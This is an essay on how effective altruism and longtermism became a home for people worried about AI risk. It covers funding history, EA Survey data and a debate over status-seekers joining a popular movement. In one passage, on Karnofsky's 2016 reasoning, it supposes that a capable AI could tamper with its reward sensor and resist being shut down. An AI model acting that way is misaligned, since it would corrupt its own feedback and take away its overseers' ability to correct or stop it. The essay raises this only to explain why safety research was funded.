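# Effective altruism and longtermism as a home for people worried about AI, and how popularity changes them

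## What effective altruism and longtermism are, and who belongs

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and then act on them. It got its name in Oxford in 2011. Longtermism, which developed within EA, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Some members give a tenth of their income to charities that hand out mosquito nets. Others campaign against cages for hens, prepare for pandemics, or try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. For about fifteen years, people who worry about AI have found colleagues, jobs, funding and friends in these communities. Members have long argued over whether popularity would bring in newcomers who care more about the jobs and esteem than about the aims.

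### The ideas

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, splits EA into an inquiry and a practice. The inquiry is into which use of a given amount of money or time would do the most good, and the practice is acting on the answers. By "good" he means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally wherever they live. Evidence includes surveys, models and argument as well as randomised trials, since nobody can run a trial to measure the probability of human extinction.

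The definition doesn't require people to believe that anyone owes a particular sacrifice. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders that MacAskill cites, 80% opposed including a sacrifice in the definition and 12.5% favoured it. One of his reasons for leaving it out is that people of very different moral outlooks can then join, whereas a demand would put many of them off. The staff of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, had tried presenting the pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and "opportunity" worked much better. Ordinary members leaned more towards duty than the leaders did. Of the 1,843 who answered a similar question in 2017, 56.5% chose "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7% chose "opportunity". *Effective altruism*, a later encyclopedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer, adds that effective altruists try to do the most good without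 violating side-constraints, which are moral rules, such as respect for other people's rights, that hold even when breaking them would produce a better result.

Longtermism comes in a weak and a strong form. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, use the weak form, which holds that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. The strong form holds that it is *the* key priority. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, at first for the strong claim. He later used "longtermism" alone for the weak claim, again choosing the more inclusive wording, because he expected many more members of the public and policymakers to accept it. Environmentalists similarly ask people to treat nature as important without insisting that nothing matters more.

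Even weak longtermism rules out some common views. Economists often discount the future by something like 1.5% a year purely because it is later. At that rate, a person who lives a thousand years from now counts for about a three-millionth as much as a person alive today, so the far future has no effect on practical decisions. Longtermists generally reject this kind of discounting, but they can still accept that parents may favour their own children, or that people have special obligations to those around them.

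Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the strong form by comparing what money can buy. They consider the decisions they think matter most: how a society or an individual spends resources, and which career to choose. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning everything from roughly a century on. They also claim that these options do much more good after that point than before it.

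Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 of a life. Greaves and MacAskill treat that as a rough ceiling on what a donor can achieve in the near term, and compare it with the value of protecting future lives. If humanity lasts about as long as other mammal species, some 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each, the future holds 100 trillion lives. Spending $100 on preventing extinction would then match the bednets if it cut the probability of extinction by one in four quadrillion (0.025 divided by 100 trillion). Larger futures favor preventing extinction even more. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected total.

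Many readers have good reasons to distrust a sum like this. Nobody can foresee most effects of an action over centuries, so a donor may have no idea whether a given gift helps or harms the far future. Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception, because it is permanent. A harder problem is that the sum relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Someone who always acts on such probabilities should also hand a wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for it, and few people think that is wise. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under changes to most of their assumptions, including the assumption that value is the total of everyone's welfare, but they concede that it may not hold if very small probabilities are treated differently.

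An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count, even if everybody lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed such risks in a 2002 paper, long before anyone spoke of longtermism, and for years people who cared about the far future described themselves as interested in "x-risk". Longtermism and concern about existential risk overlap, but they aren't the same. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, thinks that speeding up economic growth is among the best things anyone can do for the long run, and growth has little to do with preventing extinction.

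In these communities, AI safety means research and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Much of the technical research is on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are smarter than people to pursue aims compatible with human values. The policy work covers laws, standards, and agreements between companies or countries.

The rationalist community formed around blogs, especially LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members want to reason well by noticing their own biases and adjusting how confident they are in their beliefs as evidence arrives. They began worrying about AI early, largely because LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Many rationalists are also effective altruists, but plenty of people belong to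 only one of the two communities.

People often hold these views together, but someone can hold one without the others. Suppose an engineer believes there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. Eight billion people are alive, so the expected toll is 800 million deaths, which is reason enough for the engineer to quit a job and work on AI safety. The engineer can make that choice without caring about people born in a thousand years, as a longtermist would, without comparing AI with malaria or factory farming, as an effective altruist would insist on doing, and without reading LessWrong.

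### The founding organisations

Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and took its current name in 2013. According to MIRI, within about three years of the founding Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It spent years on the mathematics of alignment. Its leaders now think that this work failed to keep pace with AI development, and they campaign for a halt to that development until someone solves the problem.

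Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, with an initial term of three years. Philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists there studied civilisation's prospects, including existential risk, forecasting, the ethics of human enhancement and the consequences of future technologies. The institute counts effective altruism, longtermism, AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it helped to start. That is its own account, though its publications from those years cover all four. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

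Meanwhile, another group had started asking which charities work. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and set up GiveWell, which studies charities in depth and recommends the few it finds most convincing on results for the money. GiveWell worked on questions about malaria and poverty, using evidence from trials and accounts, while the Singularity Institute worked on questions about a technology that did not exist yet.

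Yudkowsky began writing about reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI in 2006, at first on a shared blog called Overcoming Bias. LessWrong opened in 2009 and gave his readers a place to post and argue too. MIRI describes his writing as part of an effort to build a field. It also built an audience used to long arguments with strange conclusions.

Giving What We Can started in Oxford the same year, with the philosophers Toby Ord and MacAskill among its founders. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their lives, to the organisations they believe do the most good with it. By the time MacAskill wrote his 2019 chapter, more than 3,500 people had pledged a total of over $1.5 billion. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life, and its staff give career advice. The movement had usually focused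 on donations until then. 80,000 Hours made choosing a job a moral question, like choosing a charity, and people who took its advice were likely to end up working alongside others who had done the same.

The two Oxford groups needed a legal parent organisation. On 3 December 2011, seventeen people involved voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill traces the phrase "effective altruism" to that vote. The Singularity Institute was already eleven years old and GiveWell four, so several organisations that people now think of as EA institutions are older than EA. The Centre went on to run conferences and support local groups.

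The money came from California, where Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were starting a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted guidance on giving away a fortune. They met GiveWell's staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Good Ventures and GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs in 2011 to study what someone with millions or billions of dollars should fund. GiveWell's existing research was not enough to answer that question, because it compared charities that a small donor could support, and a billionaire can also pay for science, lobbying or a whole new field of study. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and a separate organisation in June 2017. It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, and restated its aim of helping more donors besides its original ones (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

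### A philosophy, a community and a network

The phrase "effective altruism" refers to at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

Effective altruism is a philosophy, the project that MacAskill defines. A retired teacher can practice it without ever meeting another effective altruist, by comparing charities and giving to the best one. Objections to the philosophy concern its content, such as whether anyone can weigh a malaria death against a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

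Effective altruism is also a community. Its members meet at conferences, in student societies and in shared houses, and argue on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. People can enjoy the company and still doubt the philosophy. Membership in local groups varies by country. In the movement's 2024 survey, 21.9% of respondents in the United States and 25.8% in Britain belonged to one, compared with between 40% and 80% in many smaller countries.

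It is also a network of funders and organisations, with staff, budgets and grant decisions. Its funding is concentrated among very few donors. MacAskill reported in 2019 that individual donors were giving over $90 million a year to GiveWell's top charities, while Good Ventures alone, with potential assets of $14 billion, was distributing over $200 million a year in grants. The organisations have close but limited ties. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have separate staff, finances and governing bodies, yet Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures help fund GiveWell's operations, up to a cap of 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). A researcher can take a grant from this network and do good work with it without identifying as an effective altruist.

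The distinction matters to the worry about popularity because salaries and grants come from the network, while esteem and friendship come mostly from the community. Following the philosophy alone requires sacrifice and brings neither money nor status, so people seeking those have little reason to join until the network and community exist. The three can also grow at different speeds. A single large donor can double the funding without adding a member, and a bestselling book can bring in thousands of readers who never apply for a job.

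### Who answers the EA Survey

The closest thing to a census of the community is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire that the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31. Of these, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women and the rest were non-binary or self-described. Three quarters of respondents were White, and far more came from the United States than from any other country. Politically, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose libertarian. A quarter were vegan and another fifth vegetarian, far above the rates in the general population.

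Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, about 30% had attended one in the world's top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common. Part of the reason is that organisers concentrated their outreach on such universities for years. The movement is also mainly English-speaking, and English-speaking countries have many of the top-ranked universities.

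Over half of respondents had full-time jobs, though not necessarily in EA. When asked for their main way of doing good, 28.7% said they worked full time on an important cause, 26.5% said they donated, and 26% said they were building skills for later. The answers depended heavily on how involved people were. Of those who rated their own engagement at four or five out of five, 42.4% worked full time on such a cause, compared with 11.7% of the less engaged. Another 37.8% of the less engaged mainly donated. Anyone who judges the movement by its organisations' staff will therefore miss many people who have ordinary careers and donate to charity.

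The pool of respondents has changed slowly, mostly by getting older. The median age was 25 in 2014. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, while people in full-time work rose from 48.6% to 56.7%. The share whose main career plan was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate, rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15%.

| Survey year | Answered the gender question | Men | White | Median age |
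|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 |

The movement is ageing partly because the same people are getting older and partly because newcomers are older than they used to be. Respondents who joined in the earliest years were about 25 on average when they first got involved, while recent joiners were about 28, well past the usual age of an undergraduate. This is surprising given the movement's reputation for recruiting students. But the comparison includes only those early joiners who still answer surveys. If people who joined young in 2012 stayed and people who joined at forty left, the early cohorts would seem to have joined at a younger age than they really did. Recent cohorts also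 contain more women, but this could be because organisers have recruited more women lately or because women leave sooner than men.

Some changes are easier to check because Rethink Priorities can match many respondents from one survey to the next. The share on the left, as distinct from the centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024. The matched answers suggest that this was more because people moved to the centre-left than because left-wingers quit after the movement's scandals, which was one reader's explanation. Of 228 people who chose "left" in 2022 and could be followed to 2024, 61 had moved to the centre-left, and people on the left were about as likely to disappear from the data as people in the centre.

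Nobody knows how well these figures describe the whole community. Pollsters can correct a sample of voters against a census, for example by giving young women's answers more weight if the sample has too few of them. There is no census of effective altruists, and no agreed rule for who would be counted in one. The survey's organisers invite anyone who broadly identifies with EA or is engaged with it "however loosely", and anyone who sees the link can answer. They suspect that less engaged people mostly don't answer. MacAskill had the same reservation about the 2017 survey, and called its numbers suggestive but not definitive.

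How people hear about the survey also affects who answers it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, 22.6% of respondents in 2020 came through 80,000 Hours, 19.8% through the EA Forum, 15.2% through local groups and about a tenth through an email to people who had agreed to hear from the survey again. If 80,000 Hours promotes the survey less than it did the year before, or student groups forget to pass it on, the sample will look older and more committed even if the community has not changed. That could explain some of the drop in undergraduates. Changes in promotion also make the number of respondents a poor measure of the community's size. The number of people who answered the gender question doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by 41%, but the size of the community may not have changed in the same way.

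The larger imbalances are harder to attribute to differences in response rates. Men have made up between 66% and 76% of respondents in each of the eight surveys since 2014. The community could have as many women as men only if women answered the 2024 survey at less than two fifths the rate of men.

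## How effective altruism became a home for people worried about AI

When the EA Survey first asked about causes, in 2015, global poverty was clearly ahead of the rest. By 2024, AI risk was level with it. Several of the movement's founders were writing about human extinction before the movement had a name, and they argued for preventing it in much the same way as they argued for reducing poverty. Many journalists noticed this interest only in 2022, when MacAskill published a popular book on longtermism, and they described effective altruism as a charity movement that had recently changed direction.

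### One method for two causes

Anyone who ranks charities by lives saved per dollar already accepts most of the method Greaves and MacAskill use to compare bednets with preventing extinction. Many people, though, refuse to use that method where the numbers come from judgement instead of trials.

Some effective altruists took up longtermism early. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) traces the founders' writing back to the early 2000s. Toby Ord was collaborating with Nick Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare charities using public health statistics, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives by donating. Nick Beckstead,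 who helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, finished a dissertation in 2013 called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

These people met online as well as in Oxford. They argued on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, and on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's readers had been discussing AI for years. MacAskill described his new organisations on Felicifia and LessWrong and included existential risk among their causes. 80,000 Hours settled on its name after a discussion on Felicifia. The rationalists and the Oxford philosophers had been reading each other's work for some time before the Centre for Effective Altruism opened.

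Gleiberman thinks the movement's leaders talked to the public about poverty while talking to committed members about AI and existential risk. She followed the community's forums for four years and analysed 4,836 documents, but didn't interview anyone. In one of the documents, from 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk once they heard them. Beckstead talked to reporters about giving to poor people far away while he was writing his thesis on the far future.

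The dates are hard to dispute, but the motive is less clear. Giving What We Can's original pledge was specifically about poverty in developing countries, so its members had an obvious reason to talk to reporters about poverty. MacAskill has written that the thought of helping unknown future people initially left him cold, which suggests he changed his mind over a few years. Gleiberman herself accepts that the movement's longtermists are sincere. Whatever the leaders intended, the conversation at the first few meetings would probably have surprised a student who joined in 2013 after reading a newspaper article about bednets.

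### Books, conferences and careers

The Oxford philosopher Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), published by a university press, made the worry easier to take seriously outside these forums. Student groups read it together, and it argued at length that a machine much smarter than people might destroy them in pursuit of its goals.

Conferences brought in people who built AI. The Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach group that works on catastrophic risks, held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced principles for AI that several thousand AI researchers signed. Most of the signatories had no connection with effective altruism, so concern about AI was never limited to the movement. But signing took little effort, and very few of them went on to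 spend their careers on the problem.

80,000 Hours first became known for "earning to give", and its early readers might have gone into banking to pay for bednets. From 2016 on, AI and other existential risks were consistently at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. Its most recommended careers came to include technical AI research, AI policy, biosecurity and building the movement itself. A graduate who went to 80,000 Hours unsure how to do good was quite likely to be advised to work on AI. This advice also brought small AI safety organisations applicants they could not easily have found elsewhere.

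### Grants when few others paid

In 2015 most of those organisations' money came from Elon Musk, the majority funder of a three-year grant programme at the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund more of the good proposals it received, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*.

The following year Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Karnofsky explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of its arrival within twenty years at 10% or more. He was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He worried that people could misuse the technology or accidentally lose control of it. He thought an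 accidental global catastrophe was fairly unlikely, but he considered the stakes so high that, even after discounting for a "10% chance that this is relevant", he ranked the cause above anything in his organisation's work on American policy.

Donations do more against a large risk if other people aren't already dealing with it, and Karnofsky found that they weren't. Only a few organisations focused on the risk, and most had ties to effective altruism. Few of their staff worked in mainstream AI research, where the culture and institutions gave people little reason to work on the problem. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

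For years, his main doubt had been whether anyone could do anything useful about a technology that might be more than a century away. He changed his mind because he had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, and because conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were already technical problems to work on. One concerned AI systems that learn by trying to maximise a reward signal. A program that plays Atari games can only raise its score by playing well, but a more capable system acting in the real world could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist anyone who tried to shut it down.

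Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant of $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what a sympathetic funder would pay for. The technical advisers doubted the institute's mathematical research and agreed that it was unlikely to help if transformative AI came within twenty years through deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) lists reasons for the grant, including that the institute had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values and that its research might improve. A conventional science funder with the same reviews would probably have turned it down.

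Karnofsky did not want publicity for its own sake, because he believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate press stories. He worried that such stories could lead to premature or harmful regulation. He wanted to give a young field steady support over many years, and expected to spend more of his senior staff's time than money on it at first.

### What people found there

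Someone who worried about AI in 2012 or 2016 could easily feel alone. A doctoral supervisor might consider the subject a distraction, and friends might think of films about killer robots. At an effective altruism conference, they could spend a weekend with people who had read the same books and wanted to know which research to do next.

Effective altruism gave people worried about AI a lot of practical help. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the EA Forum, supported student groups, chose who could attend its EA Global conferences, and employed people to deal with conflicts between members. Its Oxford offices were in the same building as Bostrom's institute, so a philosopher worried about AI could eat lunch with people who ran a charity pledge. A student could join a reading group one year, get career advice the next and then apply for a grant, meeting some of the same people each time.

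Many people came to effective altruism for the community. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the community from outside, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. In a small community, a researcher's funder, reviewer and housemate may know each other well, or even be the same person. Such close ties make it easy to start an unusual project, but they also make it awkward to tell a colleague that the project has failed.

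### Ahmed and colleagues' study

Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is the fullest outside description of this arrangement. It treats the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and AI as one "epistemic community", meaning a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The researchers asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices keep that community going. Using qualitative methods, they traced where the main ideas came from and then examined four kinds of activity: online community building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research papers, and prize competitions.

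Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums and takes a job at a technology company building language models. The student reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings, and gradually notices that the community has shaped most of the student's big decisions and is now influencing politicians and the press. Members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations and take their ideas with them. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people need to understand this culture to judge the claims that come out of it.

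Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to give a tight-knit group much more influence. She also said she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another to play down a project's link to effective altruism. If that was common, outsiders would have struggled to tell how many apparently separate voices came from one network.

The study describes only one community, so it can't establish how unusual that community is. Physicists and economists also have their own prizes, job markets and favourite websites, and also turn students into colleagues who share their assumptions. The critics had a fairly close circle of their own too. The paper appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors,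 placed herself in the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms and often disagrees with AI safety researchers.

Nobody has published a full rebuttal. Frazier (2024) comes closest in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He cites the study and agrees that many members arrived through effective altruism, but stresses how varied they are. They live in many countries, work in fields from law to biology, and include people who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. He thinks this variety protects the community from the charge of being insular. But he defines the community so broadly that it is bound to look diverse, counting some people who have similar doubts about AI but have never called themselves members. Ahmed and colleagues studied the smaller group that reads the forums and enters the prize competitions.

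Another response disputes how the field is defined. Ahmed and colleagues write that people in AI safety generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes this as one of several definitions that put catastrophe first, and argues against defining the field so narrowly. A reader posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the few comments were mostly about the length of the paragraphs, though one commenter said they couldn't find the main point.

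*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a little evidence on whether the field checks its own work. It examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. One person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share that cite an independent check could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, so it is hard to know whether alignment researchers are any worse at this than other machine learning researchers.

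### What members think matters most

In the 2024 EA Survey, which let respondents rate several causes as top priorities, 35% gave AI risk that rating and 30% gave it to global health and poverty. About 70% rated each of the two as a top or near-top priority, and their average scores were level. Every cause had some respondents who thought it should get no resources.

Committed members leaned further towards AI. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. For causes that help people in the near term, the figures were 29.6% and 45.8%. A newcomer who becomes more involved will therefore meet more people who care about AI.

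The gap already existed two years earlier, in 2022. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, 47% of highly engaged respondents that year gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to near-term human causes. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

### Persuasion, departures and money

Effective altruism may have moved towards AI because members found the arguments persuasive, because people who preferred other causes left, or because the money and jobs were in AI. The surveys can partly separate these explanations.

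There is good evidence that people were persuaded to change causes after joining. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* asked people whether they now favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered did. Of those who had switched, 57% had started with global poverty, the most common starting point, and just over half now chose the long-term future when they had to name one broad cause. Fewer had moved the other way, as 84% of the people who chose poverty had never changed cause.

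These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion mattered. About 41% of respondents chose the long-term future, and 55% of those people had changed cause since joining. So roughly 22% of the whole sample could have been converts, though some had probably just moved from one longtermist cause to another. The remaining 18% or so had favoured the long-term future since they joined, so even before 2020 nearly half of its supporters had arrived already convinced, many of them perhaps through LessWrong. LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar respondents to choose the long-term future. People coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose it, although people already interested in AI may have been keener to ask for coaching.

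Departures are much harder to count, because people who have left rarely answer the survey. Gleiberman writes that the leaders endorsed AI as a cause more openly from about 2016, and that many of the members who resisted seem to have drifted away since 2018 while still believing in effective giving. Her only source for this is a piece from 2020. The claim is plausible, though, and such departures would make the arguments for AI look more persuasive than they were, because the 42% calculation leaves out anyone who heard them, disliked them and left. The same process could explain the difference between engaged and less engaged members, if people who care most about poverty stop going to meetings where everybody talks about AI.

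Members' support for AI work did not simply follow the funding. Their ratings of AI risk rose between 2022 and 2024, even though the movement's budget shrank after the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Animal welfare was the only other cause whose ratings rose. In the winter of 2023–24, Elsey and Moss also asked about 600 people how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they wanted more for AI and less for global health than the movement had spent in 2019. Leaders who answered a similar question in 2019 wanted still more for AI. Those dates are too far apart for a strict comparison, but the answers fit a pattern in which leaders changed their minds first, then members, and funding changed last.

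Funding still matters indirectly. A grant for AI safety turns a worried student into a full-time researcher, who then goes to conferences and answers "highly engaged" on the survey. AI also kept improving, so some members would have become more worried about it by 2024 even if nobody in the movement had discussed it.

Many members joined more for the general ideas than for a particular cause. In the same 2023–24 survey, Elsey and Moss asked whether people would still have joined if the movement had done little about the causes that most interested them at the time. The survey found that 57.2% thought they probably would have, and 31.5% thought they probably would not. People are not very reliable about what they would have done years ago, and again only those who stayed could answer. But nearly a third is a large share to have come mainly for a particular cause, and those members have less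 reason to stay if they can pursue it just as well elsewhere.

### Worry about AI without longtermism

AI is a particularly easy cause to separate from the movement. An engineer who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction within twenty years doesn't need longtermism to worry about it, and much lower odds can be enough too. Karnofsky's estimate is a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. If, purely for illustration, that AI then had a one-in-twenty chance of killing everybody, the overall risk would be 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations. A donor with $1 billion could save about 250,000 lives with bednets, at $4,000 per life. To do as well by funding AI safety, the same money would have to cut the risk by one part in 160, from 0.5% to about 0.497%. It is very hard to know whether a billion dollars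 would achieve that.

The sooner people expect dangerous AI, the less the case for working on it depends on concern for future generations. If it is a century away, almost everyone it threatens has not been born yet, and a donor has to care a good deal about future people to put it ahead of malaria. If it is ten years away, the potential victims include the donor's own children. Even an economist who discounts the future by 1.5% a year would count a death ten years from now as 86% of a death today. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that transformative AI might well take more than a hundred years, so the argument depended more on concern for future generations then than it does for someone who expects it within a decade.

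Members' survey answers suggest that many don't rely on longtermism. In 2022, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Agreement was slightly lower in 2024, when about 70% rated AI as a top or near-top priority. Together, the two surveys imply that at least about a quarter of respondents rated AI highly without agreeing with that statement. Some of them may hold the weaker view that the far future is one priority among several.

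The two beliefs tend to go together. Respondents who agreed with the statement about the long-term future gave AI higher ratings, and those who rated AI highly also wanted much more money to go to longtermist causes. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey's category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". A person who expects a catastrophe in 2030 and never thinks about the year 3000 would naturally choose it.

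People also don't need effective altruism to worry about AI. A parent who thinks AI may kill their family within ten years doesn't need to rank causes. In 2016 that parent would still have had good reason to turn to the movement, because it had most of the people working on the problem and many of the grants. Someone who came for colleagues and funding could leave when another employer offered them.

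## Why popularity might draw people who want status: the argument and the replies

By early 2018, AI safety had enough money and standing for its members to worry about whom it would attract. They argued about this on LessWrong, in the comments on *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (Raemon, 2018), which summarised several conversations with Andrew Critch, the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch advised people who wanted to help to save enough to live on for three years, quit their jobs and study AI full time until they knew what to do. One reader asked whether the community had ever tried hiring skilled people who didn't fully share its values. The answers contain most of the case that popularity harms a movement, and some good replies to it.

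### The argument

A status motive is a wish to belong or contribute for the esteem, career or connections it brings, whether or not one also shares the aims. The argument has four premises:

1. Popularity raises the rewards of belonging to a movement.
2. Larger rewards attract people who want them for their own sake.
3. The people who hire, fund and admit newcomers can't easily tell these people from the committed.
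4. Once inside, they shift the movement's standards towards whatever earns esteem.

If all four are true, a movement that becomes popular will gradually do less of what its founders wanted, even as its membership grows.

Belonging to the group of people worried about AI had become more rewarding by 2018. Raemon wrote in the comments that within ten years the group had grown from a few online discussion groups to a collection of organisations with millions of dollars, and that some of their funders had billions. Henry Kissinger had endorsed the worry that same week. In 2005, a graduate who wanted money or prestige could have done better almost anywhere than at the Singularity Institute.

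Critch had seen the second premise hold, or at least expected it to. He thought major donors should pay promising people to spend two or three years learning about AI, but he warned that once people know a donor is considering this, they seek the money whether or not they are any good. Ben Kuhn, another member of these communities, raised a similar worry about grift when far more money became available in 2022.

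The third premise follows partly from the first. When an interest in AI risk brought mostly ridicule, the ridicule helped screen out people who didn't care about the cause, because few of them would put up with it. Once the interest leads to a good salary, an applicant who mainly wants the salary has a strong incentive to read the same books as the committed applicants and give the same answers in interviews.

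Organisations can again ask for some sacrifice from people who want to join. Someone who follows Critch's advice and spends their own savings on a year of study has shown more commitment than they could in an interview. But a test like this also measures wealth and tolerance for risk. It excludes people with children to support, and people who would join out of interest in the research problems and only later come to worry about extinction.

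The fourth premise extends the problem from recruitment to the whole movement. One commenter in the thread thought it was clearly good for the AI safety community to reward useful work with status among its own members, but was less sure about serious money or status in the wider world. If those rewards grew too large, the field could attract many people who wanted them but didn't understand how to contribute. These people would also have an incentive to obscure what was important. Other alignment researchers can at least try to judge a colleague's progress on alignment, while a newspaper or a university hiring committee mostly has to rely on credentials and familiar-sounding subjects.

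The commenter passed on a point from a conversation with Oliver Habryka, one of the people who run LessWrong. A field can gain prestige if its members persuade outsiders to respect its hardest work, which for AI safety means solving the alignment problem. They can also redefine the field as something outsiders already respect, such as making self-driving cars safer. Redefining the field is often easier, and newcomers who want to get ahead will push for it.

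This can happen even if everyone is honest and every decision is defensible. Suppose a researcher who is very good at getting cars to recognise pedestrians joins an AI safety institute. The researcher naturally thinks that work is important, votes to hire others who do it, and recommends their papers. After a few years the institute has more publications, better university connections and fewer people working on alignment.

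A broader definition doesn't prove that this has happened, though. People can have good intellectual reasons to broaden a field, and some researchers have argued on the merits that AI safety should cover more than preventing catastrophe. The change would support the argument only if it followed what earns esteem more closely than it followed new evidence about what is dangerous.

### Replies from the same thread

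One contributor rejected the assumption that the wrong motive leads to the wrong work. This person had started working on alignment mainly to get attention on LessWrong, without being much invested in it, and said another contributor had admitted something similar. The first contributor recommended offering mainstream incentives such as feedback, popularity, citations and money. Funders could then set the terms and correct people whose thinking was going wrong. The contributor thought the community spent too much effort on removing barriers and too little on creating incentives.

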